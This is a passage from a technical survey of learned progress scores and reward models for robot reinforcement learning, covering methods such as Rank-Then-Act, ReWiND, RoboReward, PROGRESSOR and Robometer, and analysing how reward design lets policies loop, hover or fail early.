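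Neither GVL nor VLAC is good at ranking attempts by quality. On the test of this ability, GVL scored 0.199 and the two sizes of VLAC scored 0.077 and 0.049. RoboReward and Robometer, whose training included failures, scored between 0.465 and 0.655.

### Rank-Then-Act: training the ranker

GVL relies on whatever ability to order frames a model already has. Rank-Then-Act, which Maksyuta and colleagues released in July 2026, trains this ability by reinforcement learning:

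1. The researchers cut expert videos into clips of 15 frames, keep the first frame as an anchor and shuffle the rest.
2. The model, called the ranker here, describes each shuffled frame and gives it a rank, with higher ranks for later frames.
3. Its reward is the Spearman correlation between these ranks and the true order. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.
4. A training algorithm called GRPO compares several answers to the same clip and makes the better ones more likely.

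Most of the experiments used Game Boy games, mainly Catrap. The researchers cropped the game images so that a display of time or remaining lives couldn't reveal the order. On almost all training videos, the correlation passed 0.9 within 300 training steps.

They then tested rankers on levels other than the ones they had trained on. This is part of the resulting matrix, with one column for each set of training videos:

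| Tested on | No training | Level 1 | Level 4 | All eight levels | Other Game Boy games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Level 2 | −0.09 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Level 3 | −0.05 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Level 4 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Level 5 | −0.09 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Level 6 | −0.07 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
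| Level 7 | −0.04 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Level 8 | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

Without training, the model did no better than chance. Training on other games helped on every level, so part of what the ranker learns is general, but transfer between levels was uneven. The ranker trained on level 4 alone had a slightly higher average across the eight levels than the one trained on all levels together (0.58 against 0.57), although Maksyuta and colleagues conclude that training on all levels together transfers best.

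### Rewarding a policy for frames in the right order

The ranker stays fixed while the policy trains. Every 15 steps, the ranker receives the last 15 frames in two different random orders, with the oldest frame as the anchor. The reward is the average Spearman correlation between the ranker's ranks and the true order, and it is zero on all other steps. The policy therefore gets a high reward if a ranker trained on expert demonstrations can order the policy's frames correctly from the images. Standing still earns zero reward on average, because identical frames can't be put in order.

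The table shows how often policies completed three Catrap levels and the opening part of another game, Kirby.

| Source of the reward | Level 2 | Level 4 | Level 6 | Kirby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-Then-Act, main experiment | 100% | 72% | 32% | 7% |
| Ranker trained on other Game Boy games | 100% | 47% | 60% | 20% |
| Ranker trained on Meta-World robot videos | 100% | 87% | 53% | 13% |
| Ranker trained on videos of sofa assembly | 100% | 7% | 20% | 0% |
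| Ranker without training (GVL) | 47% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Success signal only | 50% | 7% | 20% | 40% |

Rank-Then-Act beat the success signal alone on all three Catrap levels but did far worse than it on Kirby. The main experiment used five random seeds, and the runs with other training videos used three. Standard deviations reached about 35 points in the rows shown, so the ranking of the middle rows is uncertain.

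The ranker trained on robot arms, without any Catrap videos, produced a reward that worked about as well as the one in the main experiment. The reward may therefore partly measure whether frames change in a consistent, visible direction, rather than how close the player is to solving the level. Such a reward would still work where most of these changes lead towards the goal.

In PointMaze, a simulated U-shaped maze, Rank-Then-Act had a higher success rate than Rank2Reward, both with and without a discriminator. On Meta-World, ranking alone did worse than the versions with a discriminator. With a discriminator added, Rank-Then-Act roughly matched Rank2Reward overall and did better on opening and closing doors. Rank-Then-Act used one ranker for all the tasks, while Rank2Reward needed a new one for each.

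### Can a policy still exploit the correlation?

Maksyuta and colleagues suggest that their approach "may help avoid reward hacking". The reward can't exceed 1, so a single frame with a mistakenly huge score can't dominate training. A policy also can't collect reward by waiting in a high-scoring position. In the best training runs, the correlations between reward and success were 0.76, 0.87 and 0.42 on the three Catrap levels, but only 0.13 on Kirby.

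However, the formula does not account for the size of an advance. Suppose an arm opens a drawer by 5 cm in each of three 15-step windows, then pushes it shut by 15 cm in the fourth. With a ranker that orders the frames by how far the drawer is open, the correlation is +1 for each slow advance and −1 for the quick retreat, so the rewards total +2 even though the drawer is back where it started. A reward equal to the change in position would add up to zero.

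This loop follows from the formula, but the researchers don't report a policy that learned it. It would take 60 steps, within the 64-step limit they used for the Game Boy games. Steady progress through all four windows would get +4, more than the loop. But if the episode ends at success, a policy that finishes in one window gets only +1, so the loop gets more reward than finishing quickly.

A ranker may not even give the retreat −1. The oldest frame in each window is the anchor, so when the drawer closes, the anchor shows an open drawer. The ranker could then put the closing frames in their true order and give the retreat a positive reward.

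The researchers found signs of this problem in their own test. They made videos that repeatedly played expert recordings of a door opening and of the maze forwards and backwards, then added up the reward over windows of different lengths. With one-second windows, the total kept rising throughout the loop. With windows of three to five seconds it levelled off or fell, and with longer ones the reward was close to zero. The retreats were reversed copies of the advances, so the test doesn't cover a slow advance followed by a quick retreat. The researchers also scored only prepared videos and didn't let a policy search for loops that increase the total reward.

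In another experiment, reward rose during training but success did not, because each attempt lasted only 15 steps and the level took longer to finish. Starting new attempts from where the best previous one ended solved this. The policy wasn't necessarily exploiting the ranker, but it was impossible to tell from the reward alone whether the policy would ever finish the level.

Calculating one correlation over the whole attempt would make the drawer loop less rewarding. With evenly sampled frames and a perfect ranker, an attempt that advanced slowly for three quarters of its length and then retreated quickly would earn about 0.5, compared with 1 for steady progress to the goal. Maksyuta and colleagues tried a single reward at the end of each attempt, though not to prevent loops. A small neural network used as the policy solved levels 2 and 4 every time with this reward, compared with 79% and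 27% of the time with a reward every 15 steps. A vision-language model used as the policy with the single reward solved level 2 only a third of the time and never solved level 4 or 6.

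## Turning a progress score into a reward

Even if a progress model scores every frame correctly, an arm trained with it can learn to leave the drawer almost fully open, because what the arm learns also depends on how the score is turned into a reward. Let Φ be a perfect score that rises from 0 to 1 as the drawer opens. Suppose an attempt ends only when the drawer is fully open, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

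If the drawer starts at 0.9, the arm can hold it there or open it fully on the next step. If the drawer starts at 0.4, the arm can move it back and forth between 0.4 and 0.6, one step each way, or open it fully in one step. The table gives the total discounted reward for each choice.

| Reward at each step | Hold at 0.9 | Finish from 0.9 | Loop between 0.4 and 0.6 | Finish from 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
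| New score | 90 | 1 | 50.1 | 1 |
| Logarithm of the new score | −10.5 | 0 | −71.3 | 0 |
| Change in score | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Change in score, with losses set to zero | 0 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 0.6 |
| Change in score, plus 1 for success | 0 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.6 |

### Hovering, looping and giving up

If the score itself is the reward, holding the drawer at a score of 0.9 forever gives a discounted return of 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90, while opening it fully gives 1 and ends the attempt. A success bonus would have to exceed 89 to make finishing better. If the attempt continued after success, the arm would receive 1 per step with the drawer open, for a discounted return of 100, and finishing would give a higher return than holding.

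Rank2Reward uses the logarithm of the score, which is negative at every step before success, so the arm has an incentive to finish. But it also has an incentive to end the attempt early by failing. Suppose the arm needs ten more steps at a score of 0.5 before it can pull the drawer open. With a discount factor of 0.99, those steps give a total reward of −6.63. If it knocks the drawer off the table instead, the score falls to 0.01 and the attempt ends with a higher total reward of −4.61.

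When each step has a cost of 1, the arm can lower its total cost by failing early. Amin and colleagues prevent this by adding a large penalty for failure. They don't discount future costs, so finishing N steps from now has a total cost of N. A penalty larger than the number of steps in the longest possible attempt therefore makes failing early worse than finishing late. In rollouts of a fixed length, the arm can't end the attempt early, so the problem doesn't arise.

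Setting losses to zero keeps noisy dips in the score from reducing the reward, but it also lets the arm collect reward by moving back and forth. Each trip from 0.4 to 0.6 adds 0.2, and the way back subtracts nothing. Even a loop that takes 20 steps earns 1.1 in total, and a loop earns less than finishing at once only if it takes more than about 40 steps. The arm can also collect reward from noise, gaining about 0.5 by doing nothing if the score of a motionless drawer flickers between 0.50 and 0.51.

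In a 1998 experiment with a simulated bicycle, the designers rewarded progress towards a destination but did not penalize riding away from it. According to the blog FF's Notes, riding in a circle then earned more reward than arriving. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give a similar example of a soccer robot that gets a bonus for reaching the ball and can earn more reward by touching it repeatedly than by scoring.

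Using the plain change in score as the reward largely avoids both problems. Holding the drawer still gives no reward, and in a loop, the loss on the way back cancels nearly all the gain. But finishing from a score of 0.9 adds only 0.1, so a small risk of failure can make trying worse than holding still. Suppose that pulling the last stretch succeeds with probability p and otherwise breaks the handle, ending the attempt at a score of 0.3. The expected reward is 0.1p − 0.6(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 86%. With a success bonus of 1, the threshold falls to 35%, and with a bonus of 10 it falls to 6%. If the only reward were for success, any chance of success would make pulling better than holding still.

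Liu and colleagues relate TimeRewarder's reward, a predicted change plus a bonus, to potential-based shaping. But the predicted change isn't the difference between two scores, so the predictions around a loop may not add up to zero. If the model predicted +0.02 for opening the drawer slightly and −0.01 for closing it again, each round trip would add 0.01 to the total reward. Rank-Then-Act's correlation reward can also reward loops, as in the earlier drawer example.

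### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known failures of this kind to rewards that lack a particular form. Their method keeps the task reward and adds

F = γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state)

where Φ, the *potential*, can be any bounded score. Adding F never changes which policies are best.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose an attempt passes through states with potentials Φ₀, Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on up to Φ_T. The discounted total of the added rewards is

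(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + … + γᵀ⁻¹(γΦ_T − Φ_{T−1})

The first bracket contains γΦ₁ and the second contributes −γΦ₁, so they cancel. The same happens to every potential between the first and the last, which leaves

γᵀΦ_T − Φ₀

If the attempt never ends, γᵀ shrinks to zero, and so does the first term. If it ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. The total is −Φ₀ in both cases. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so every policy gets the same constant and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

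With the drawer at 0.9, each step of holding adds 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.009, for a discounted total of −0.9 over an endless attempt. Finishing adds 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, the same amount, so only the task reward differs between the two. With a task reward of 1 for success, finishing totals 0.1 and holding totals −0.9.

An open drawer gets a potential of zero, even though its score is 1, because it is a final state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that shaping subtracts each potential on the following step, and a final state has no following step. If the designer leaves the final potential equal to the score, the best policy can change. Suppose the arm is at 0.9 with one step left before a time limit. It can hold, or it can attempt a risky pull that drops the score to 0 if it fails. The shaped reward then favours holding whenever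 the pull has less than a 45% chance of success, whereas the task reward alone favours pulling if there is any chance of success.

Setting the final potential to zero has a drawback when the task reward is zero except at the goal. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that all attempts that begin from the same start and miss the goal then receive the same total reward. A robot arm that runs out of time at a progress score of 0.9 receives no more than one that never touched the handle. The paper therefore keeps nonzero final potentials, which speeds up learning but gives up the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy.

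Shaping with a final potential of zero can still help, because the arm receives a reward soon after a good movement and gives it back later. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, studies algorithms that estimate the total reward to expect from each action in each state, and proves that a learner that starts with the potentials as its estimates makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards. The progress score therefore acts as a first guess at the total reward, which experience can correct.

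### What the theorem does not promise

Many of the methods covered so far have only videos, so there is no task reward to preserve. If F is the whole reward, every policy's total reward is −Φ₀, and a policy that never moves is as good as any other. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that, in general, this kind of invariance is undefined when a learned reward replaces the task reward, unless an explicit construction relates the two.

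The plain change in score does rank policies without a task reward, because it departs slightly from the potential-based form:

Φ(new) − Φ(old) = [γΦ(new) − Φ(old)] + (1 − γ)Φ(new)

With γ = 0.99, rewarding the change in score from one frame to the next equals potential-based shaping plus one hundredth of the new score. If an attempt never ends, only that added term affects which policy earns the higher return.

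The cancellation also requires a state to have the same potential when the arm arrives as when it leaves. Some progress models build each score on the previous one, so the same image can get 0.5 on one visit and 0.7 on another. The proof still holds if the program stores each score and uses it for both the step into the state and the step out of it. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the guarantee to potentials that depend on all the states visited so far. Learning may still be worse, because an algorithm given only the current image can't predict a reward that depends on earlier ones.

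Retraining the progress model during policy training can break the cancellation. If each state's score is 0.01 higher on arrival than on departure, the errors add up to about 1 over an endless attempt, as much as the reward for success. Bahrpeyma describes a consistent form for changing potentials, which uses the same version of the model to score a state on arrival and on departure. Algorithms that reuse stored experience from many versions of the model can easily violate this requirement.

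### Robo-Dopamine and the semantic trap

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, apply potential-based shaping to a vision-language progress model. They warn that rewarding the plain change in score leads to a "semantic trap", in which the robot reaches a state that looks nearly finished and stays there. Over an endless attempt, the changes add up to

−Φ₀ + (1 − γ)(Φ₁ + γΦ₂ + γ²Φ₃ + …)

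Apart from a constant, the robot is therefore maximising its accumulated score, just as if the score itself were the reward.

For a perfect score, the danger is smaller than this argument implies. If the attempt ends at step T with a score of 1, the total includes a final term, γᵀ⁻¹, equal to the value of holding a score of 1 forever. Finishing therefore gives a higher total than holding at 0.9, as the table shows. The trap arises only if the last stretch is risky, as with the handle that might break, or if the model gives an unfinished task a score close to 1.

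Their progress model compares images from several cameras before and after a movement, and also receives images of the start and the goal. Like VLAC, it predicts a forward movement as a share of the progress remaining, but it predicts a backward movement as a share of the progress already made. Its labels depend less on the demonstrator's pace than t/T does, because people mark where each subtask begins and ends, and every subtask counts equally toward the total. The researchers trained the model on about 3,400 hours of robot and human video, then adapted it to each new task with one demonstration.

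The score is the average of three estimates: one adds the predicted change to the previous score, one compares the current images with the start, and one compares them with the goal. The reward is γΦ(new) − Φ(old), where Φ is the score and γ is the discount factor, plus 1 when the score reaches 0.95.

In simulation, shaping made learning faster but hardly changed the final success rate, as the theorem would suggest. On ten tasks, the average success rate was 81.0% with shaping and 79.9% with a reward for success alone. With shaping, the number of attempts needed to reach 80% of the final success rate fell from 560 to 395. On eight real-robot tasks, the success rate was 95.2% with shaping, 68.0% with the success reward alone, and 9.8% with copying 50 demonstrations. Real-robot training also relied on human operators, who corrected unsafe actions.

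Tan and colleagues tested the system with parts removed on three of the real-robot tasks. Without the potential-based form, success fell from 85.0% to 41.3%, the largest drop of any change they tested. They report that the robot reached "good-enough" states and stagnated there. However, their analysis pairs the full formula with a success reward but not the plain change in score. If the version they tested also lacked that reward, its absence would explain some of the drop. Using only one of the three progress estimates lowered success to between 62.5% and 70.0%, so the accuracy of the score also mattered.

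The guarantee is also limited because the success reward comes from the same progress model. If the model gives 0.95 to a block that is only halfway into its slot, the robot receives a reward of 1 for leaving it there. Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for that mistaken reward. Tan and colleagues' proof also assumes attempts that never end, and their reward formula doesn't set the final potential to zero. To limit errors on unfamiliar images, they propose an optional check that compares the estimates from the start and from the goal and makes smaller updates when the two disagree.

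### Labelling actions instead of rewarding them

A progress score can also improve a policy without serving as a reward during the robot's attempts. Amin and colleagues use theirs to label actions that the robot has already taken. Their π\*0.6 is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The training method, called RECAP, repeats four steps:

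1. Robots attempt the task. People record whether each attempt succeeded, and in some attempts they take over to correct a mistake.
2. The researchers update the value model, which predicts minus the number of steps left until success, using all the data collected for the task.
3. A program calculates the *advantage* of each action, meaning how much better things went than the value model expected, and labels the action positive or negative.
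4. The policy learns to copy all the actions, good and bad, with the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" as an extra input. When the robot works on its own, it receives the positive text.

With N = 50 steps of looking ahead, the advantage is

A = (rewards over the next 50 steps) + V(50 steps later) − V(now)

Each step gives a reward of −1. Suppose the value model predicts 200 more steps now and 130 more after 50 steps. The advantage is −50 − 130 + 200 = 20, which means the robot is 20 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the second prediction were 170 instead, the advantage would be −20. If the robot holds the drawer still for those 50 steps, the prediction stays at 200 and the advantage is −50. The advantage is 0 when the robot advances exactly as predicted.

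This is the same calculation as potential-based shaping summed over 50 steps, with the value as the potential and no discounting. A good label therefore requires faster progress than usual, whereas a plain change in score rewards any progress.

Amin and colleagues usually set the cut-off between positive and negative labels so that about 40% of the time steps in the robot's attempts count as positive, rather than setting it at zero. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they lowered this to about 10%, because the policy trained on demonstrations was reliable but slow. Setting the cut-off by percentage makes the labels less sensitive to scale. Multiplying all the value model's predictions by the same factor would leave most actions with the same rank, and so the same label. Human corrections always count as positive, on the assumption that the operator's actions are good.

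The robots folded laundry, made espresso and assembled cardboard boxes. Training the model on the robots' own experience, after it had trained on demonstrations, more than doubled its successes per hour and roughly halved its failure rate on espresso and on the harder laundry task, which included many kinds of clothing. Final success rates were above 90% on every task except the harder laundry. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight.

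For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts each, without human corrections, raised the number of successes per hour by 50%. For boxes, each round had 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections. Successes per hour fell after the first round, then reached twice their original level after the second. In a test of whether the method could remove one specific mistake, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position where the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds, it succeeded 97% of the time.

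On T-shirts and shorts, RECAP also did much better than two other methods that used the same data and the same kind of advantage. One was a version of PPO. The other copied actions with higher advantages more strongly, and its policy had a reasonable success rate but was slower. This comparison supports the labelling method, but it doesn't test whether predicted time to success is a better basis for the labels than another progress score.

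Labels limit how a policy can exploit the value model, because the policy learns only from actions that a person or a robot has taken. Before the next round, people also judge whether the new attempts succeeded, so a policy that stops just short of the goal produces failures that the value model can learn from. The method still takes human work, since Amin and colleagues needed people to judge attempts, make corrections and reset the scene. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts the method to humanoid robots in shops, with a value model whose only inputs are camera images and the instruction. These robots also don't need the value model while they work, but if the model fails to detect a mistake during training, it can still label that mistake positive.

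## Training the score on failures as well as successes

A robot arm that is still learning to open a drawer mostly fails. It stops short of the handle, closes its gripper on air, or bumps the drawer and moves on. Images of these failures fall outside the training distribution of a progress model trained only on successful videos, so its training doesn't determine their scores.

In one experiment, *Robometer* trains a version of its model only on time labels from successful videos, then tests it on robots in new scenes. Within successful attempts, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.93 with time. But the final score of a successful attempt was on average only 0.08 higher than that of a failed one, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a policy trained on this score would get little more reward for succeeding than for failing.

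Adding failed videos with the usual labels would make the model worse, because t/T rises during failures too. The model needs examples with low scores from another source.

### Playing a success backwards

The cheapest source is the successful videos themselves. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, train a model that receives a written instruction and all the frames so far, and predicts t/T. They add two kinds of artificial failure:

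- *Wrong task.* The model sees a video of one task with the instruction for another. Every frame gets the label 0.
- *Rewound video.* A program stops a video at a random frame and plays some of the earlier frames in reverse. The labels go back down with them.

If the program stops a 100-frame drawer video at frame 60 and rewinds it by 20 frames, the labels rise to 0.60 and then fall to 0.40. The edited video looks like an arm pulling the drawer partly open and letting it slide back.

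Rewinding reuses a video's images with their original labels, so frame 40 gets 0.40 whether the video is playing forward or backward. A network that scored single images would therefore learn nothing from rewound videos. ReWiND's network takes the whole sequence as input, so without rewound videos it could learn that a longer video means more progress. Rewound videos are counterexamples, because progress falls as they run backward. To reduce the same risk, Zhang and colleagues mark only the first frame's position. When they marked every position, the rank correlation with time on successful videos of new tasks rose from 0.79 to 0.85, but the model became worse at telling failures from successes.

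They measured that second ability on 17 simulated Meta-World tasks that were absent from the training data. For each task, they took two failures, two near-successes and two successes from a policy at different stages of training, and compared the model's ranking with the correct one. The rank correlation was 0.82 for the full model, 0.71 for a version with every position marked and 0.56 for a version without rewinding. The models with and without rewinding both ordered the frames of their training videos perfectly, so a test on those videos would not have shown the difference. The researchers also trained Video-Language Critic, a ranking model, on the same successful demonstrations. Its scores had a correlation of 0.62 with time on new successes, but its rank correlation on this test was −0.18 because it tended to score failures above successes.

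The reward for policy training was the score plus a bonus for success. On eight new Meta-World tasks, policies reached a success rate of 79% after 100,000 steps (averaged over the middle half of the results), about twice the rate with Video-Language Critic. Policies that received only the success bonus stayed near zero. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice per task raised the average success rate over five tasks from 12% to 68%. A person watched the robot, signalled each success and reset the scene. Zhang and colleagues didn't use the model to detect success because its range of scores varied too much between new tasks. The person's signal also ended the attempt, so the robot couldn't keep collecting reward for a success that the model scored but that hadn't happened.

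### The same video with a different instruction

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) changes the instruction more carefully. Its model marks a whole attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Most of the videos come from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of robot demonstrations, and start with a mark of 5.

To create examples with lower marks, the researchers have a vision-language model describe the video and language models propose instructions that the same video would fulfil only partly or not at all. For example, one video shows a robot putting a pepper in a pot on a stove. It counts as partial progress if the instruction is to place the pepper on a shelf, because the robot at least moved the pepper, and as a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. The researchers also cut videos short and keep the original instruction. Finally, a vision-language model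 checks the examples and discards those whose mark doesn't fit the written criteria.

The training set has 45,072 examples, including real attempts from RoboArena, a project in which people score robot policies. The researchers tested the smaller of their two models on examples that people had checked. The table gives the average error in marks.

| Training data | All test data | RoboArena only |
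|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any artificial failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Training on artificial failures greatly reduced the overall error but made no real difference on RoboArena, where the failures are real. Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena's failures, which all come from one type of robot, are too narrow for a general model. That is plausible, but the other test examples come from the same editing process as the training examples, so the large improvement mainly shows that the model learned to recognise edited failures. The comparison doesn't show how well a model trained on edited failures would recognise real ones on a robot with no recorded failures.

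A trial on a real robot arm gives more direct evidence. The researchers used reinforcement learning to improve an existing policy, giving it a single reward at the end of each attempt, and tested it 20 times on each task.

| Source of the reward | Putting a toy monkey on a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model | 10% | 45% |
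| RoboReward, larger model | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Both tasks were new to the reward model. Its scores were good enough to teach most of the drawer task, though a person's yes-or-no judgments still worked better.

### Lowering the score of the policy's own attempts

Neither edited videos nor TimeRewarder's reversed pairs can show a gripper closing beside the handle, but a policy in training produces such images all the time. Some methods therefore continue training on the policy's attempts. Rank2Reward uses the attempts to train its separate discriminator. *PROGRESSOR*, which Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, uses them to train the progress model itself.

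PROGRESSOR receives three images: a start i, a current frame j and a goal g. In an expert video, the label is the current frame's relative position between the other two:

δ = |j − i| / |g − i|

The model predicts a normal distribution over this position, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so it can express doubt about ambiguous images. Its target has a mean of δ and a standard deviation of 1/(g − i), or a fixed minimum if that is larger. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target and the prediction. The reward is

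r = μ − 0.4 × H

where H is the entropy of the predicted distribution, which grows with the logarithm of σ. Doubt is expensive under this formula. If two images have the same μ but the second has four times the standard deviation, its reward is lower by 0.4 × log 4, or about 0.55. That is more than the arm would gain in μ by moving halfway from the start to the goal.

The entropy term doesn't help when the model is confidently wrong, so Ayalew and colleagues add a step they call *push-back*. At regular intervals during policy training, they take frames from recent rollouts and train the model to predict 0.9 times its current estimate for each frame. They also keep training it on expert videos with the correct labels.

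Many images appear in both sources. Suppose the correct label for an image is δ, the two losses have equal weight, and the image comes up n times as often in rollouts as in expert videos. The expert loss pulls the prediction up in proportion to δ − μ, and push-back pulls it down in proportion to 0.1nμ. The two balance at

μ = δ / (1 + 0.1n)

With n = 1, the image keeps 91% of its correct score. Goal proximity, the earlier method that labels all rollout frames 0, would give it half the correct score. With n = 10, PROGRESSOR's score also drops to half. The score of an image that occurs only in rollouts can fall towards zero, because only the image's resemblance to expert images keeps its score up.

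Push-back is meant to lower the scores of an arm waving in mid-air, but it applies to successful attempts too. Suppose the policy opens the drawer by hooking the handle from below, which no demonstrator did. If each round of push-back reached its target, seven rounds would cut the scores of those frames by more than half. The policy would then learn to abandon a method that works. PROGRESSOR has no success signal that could exempt such attempts.

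Something similar may have happened in the experiments on the simplest task, reaching for a target. The researchers trained one model on 100 expert videos for each of six Meta-World tasks, then used its reward alone to train policies for 1.5 million steps. On the reaching task, the policy succeeded often after a tenth of the training, but then its return declined. The decline was smaller without push-back. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that the model was penalising behaviour that already closely resembled the expert's. Under the formula, this could happen because an arm that reaches the target early and stays there fills its rollouts with images of the target, so n is largest for the best images.

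On harder tasks, the benefits of push-back outweighed its drawbacks. It helped most with door opening and hammering. With it, PROGRESSOR overtook the other methods' final results on drawer opening and hammering in a tenth of the training steps, and it did well on door opening and peg insertion, where almost all of them failed. But TimeRewarder did better than PROGRESSOR in Liu and colleagues' comparison without training its score on rollouts. Its negative examples are all reversed pairs of expert frames.

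PROGRESSOR's real-robot results don't test push-back, because the model stayed fixed after training on about 1.3 million frames of people working in kitchens. For each task, the model weighted the steps of 40 recorded attempts, and a policy learned to copy the attempts using those weights. Half the attempts were failures, such as a gripper missing the drawer handle by a few centimetres. On average over four tasks, these policies beat copying without weights and copying with weights from VIP, R3M or GVL.

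*ProgAgent* (Tan, Adineera and Kim, 2026) uses a blunter version of push-back. It trains the model to predict a mean of zero and a high variance for all rollout frames, however good the model's current estimate is. This could make the problem with new successes worse. Amin and colleagues avoid that problem for π\*0.6 by having people record which attempts succeeded, so only the failures get low values.

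### Comparing a failure with a success

Even when an attempt is known to have failed, it is unclear what score each frame should get. An arm may approach the drawer well, grasp the handle and slip only at the end. *Robometer*, presented at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in July 2026, avoids having to label these frames. Its model learns progress from successful videos, and learns from failures by comparing them with successes.

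The model is a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. In training, it receives an instruction and two videos of eight frames each, and its loss has three parts:

1. *Progress.* After each frame of the first video, the model predicts t/T. This part applies to successful videos, and with few exceptions the researchers leave it out for failures.
2. *Success.* After each of these frames, the model also predicts whether the task is complete.
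3. *Preference.* After seeing both videos, the model predicts which one better follows the instruction.

There are three kinds of preference pairs. The first is a success and a failure at the same task, or two attempts with different human scores. The second is two videos of different tasks, with the instruction for one of them. The third is a video and its rewound version, as in ReWiND. The model also learns to predict zero progress for the video of the wrong task and falling progress for rewound frames.

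Both videos have the same number of frames, so the model can't judge quality by length. It processes the two videos together. A Bradley–Terry version, which scores each video separately, was much worse at ranking attempts.

The comparison therefore doesn't directly constrain the progress score. The model could rank the success above the failure and still predict high progress for the failure. Any benefit to the progress score has to come through the parts of the network that both predictions share, and the results on new scenes show that it does. The ranking column gives Kendall's τ for attempts of different quality.

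| Training | Correlation with time | Ranking of attempts | Final score, success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With preferences, no recorded failures | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With preferences and recorded failures | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The correlation with time barely changes, while the gap between success and failure quadruples. More than half of that improvement was achieved without recorded failures. Artificial failures, made by rewinding videos, remained more useful than real ones even in the full model, which used both. Removing the rewound videos lowered the ranking score from 0.64 to 0.48, while removing pairs with worse attempts at the same task lowered it only to 0.59.

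The small number of real failures may be part of the reason. The training collection has 1,059,370 recordings from people and 21 types of robot. Of these, 140,299 come from sources that mix successes with failures, but about 102,000 of those are from simulators. The other 38,000 or so are from real robots. They make up less than 4% of the collection, and some of them are successes.

Comparisons also use successful videos with unreliable time labels. t/T often keeps rising after the task is done because people keep recording. For most sources, the researchers watched ten videos, marked where the task ended and gave all later frames a label of 1. In one dataset, they put the end at 70% of the recording. Where the end point varied too much, they used the videos only for comparisons.

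### When the reward model decides what counts as success

The researchers then used Robometer to train a real robot, with people only resetting the scene and not judging the attempts. They started from π0, a general robot policy, and left it unchanged. π0 turns random noise into movements, so they trained a second, smaller policy to choose the noise. Robometer's progress score was the reward, and its success prediction ended each attempt.

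On one task, the robot had to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on a table. Training with Robometer for at most 45 minutes raised the success rate from 20% to 85%. With RoboReward's smaller model in its place, the rate reached 55%. On a longer task, putting corn in a pot and then putting the lid on, Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 70%, while with RoboReward it stayed at 20%. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

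The researchers trace the difference to false positives. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot did something unrelated, such as picking up the wrong object. The attempt then ended as a success, and training reinforced the mistake. This happened even though RoboReward had been trained on thousands of videos paired with wrong instructions. However, Lee and colleagues designed it to score complete attempts, but here it had to score every frame during an attempt. In their own trial, a false positive could reward a bad attempt but couldn't end it early.

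A smaller experiment isolates the effect of the training data. The researchers trained policies from scratch on two simulated tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave, with different versions of Robometer as the reward. Policies learned fastest with the version whose training data included failures, needing between a quarter and a half as much practice as they did with a reward for success alone.

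### Too few recorded failures

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* that the shortage of real failure data now limits reward models. They tested ReWiND, GVL with OpenAI's GPT-5, and Robo-Dopamine on real attempts from RoboArena. For each pair of attempts at the same task, they checked whether the model gave the higher total to the attempt that people had scored higher, which guessing would do half the time.

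On picking up and placing objects, the models ranked 72% to 77% of pairs correctly. Accuracy fell as tasks became more delicate, and on tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard, it was between 52% and 62%. In one video, a robot pours nuts and some land outside the plate, yet the scores from GVL and ReWiND keep rising. In another, two arms lift a lid and knock it into a bowl they were told to avoid, but all three models still score the attempt highly. Adding up the scores of all frames can favour longer attempts, which may explain some of the ranking errors, but not why scores rise during a spill.

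The researchers then gave GVL examples of failures in its prompt. Written descriptions hardly helped. Adding videos of the failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, but not on tool use. Tool use also required a score for every frame of the failed example, which improved accuracy by about 10%. To get these scores, the researchers had GVL score a pair of attempts ten times and kept a set of answers that agreed with the human preference.

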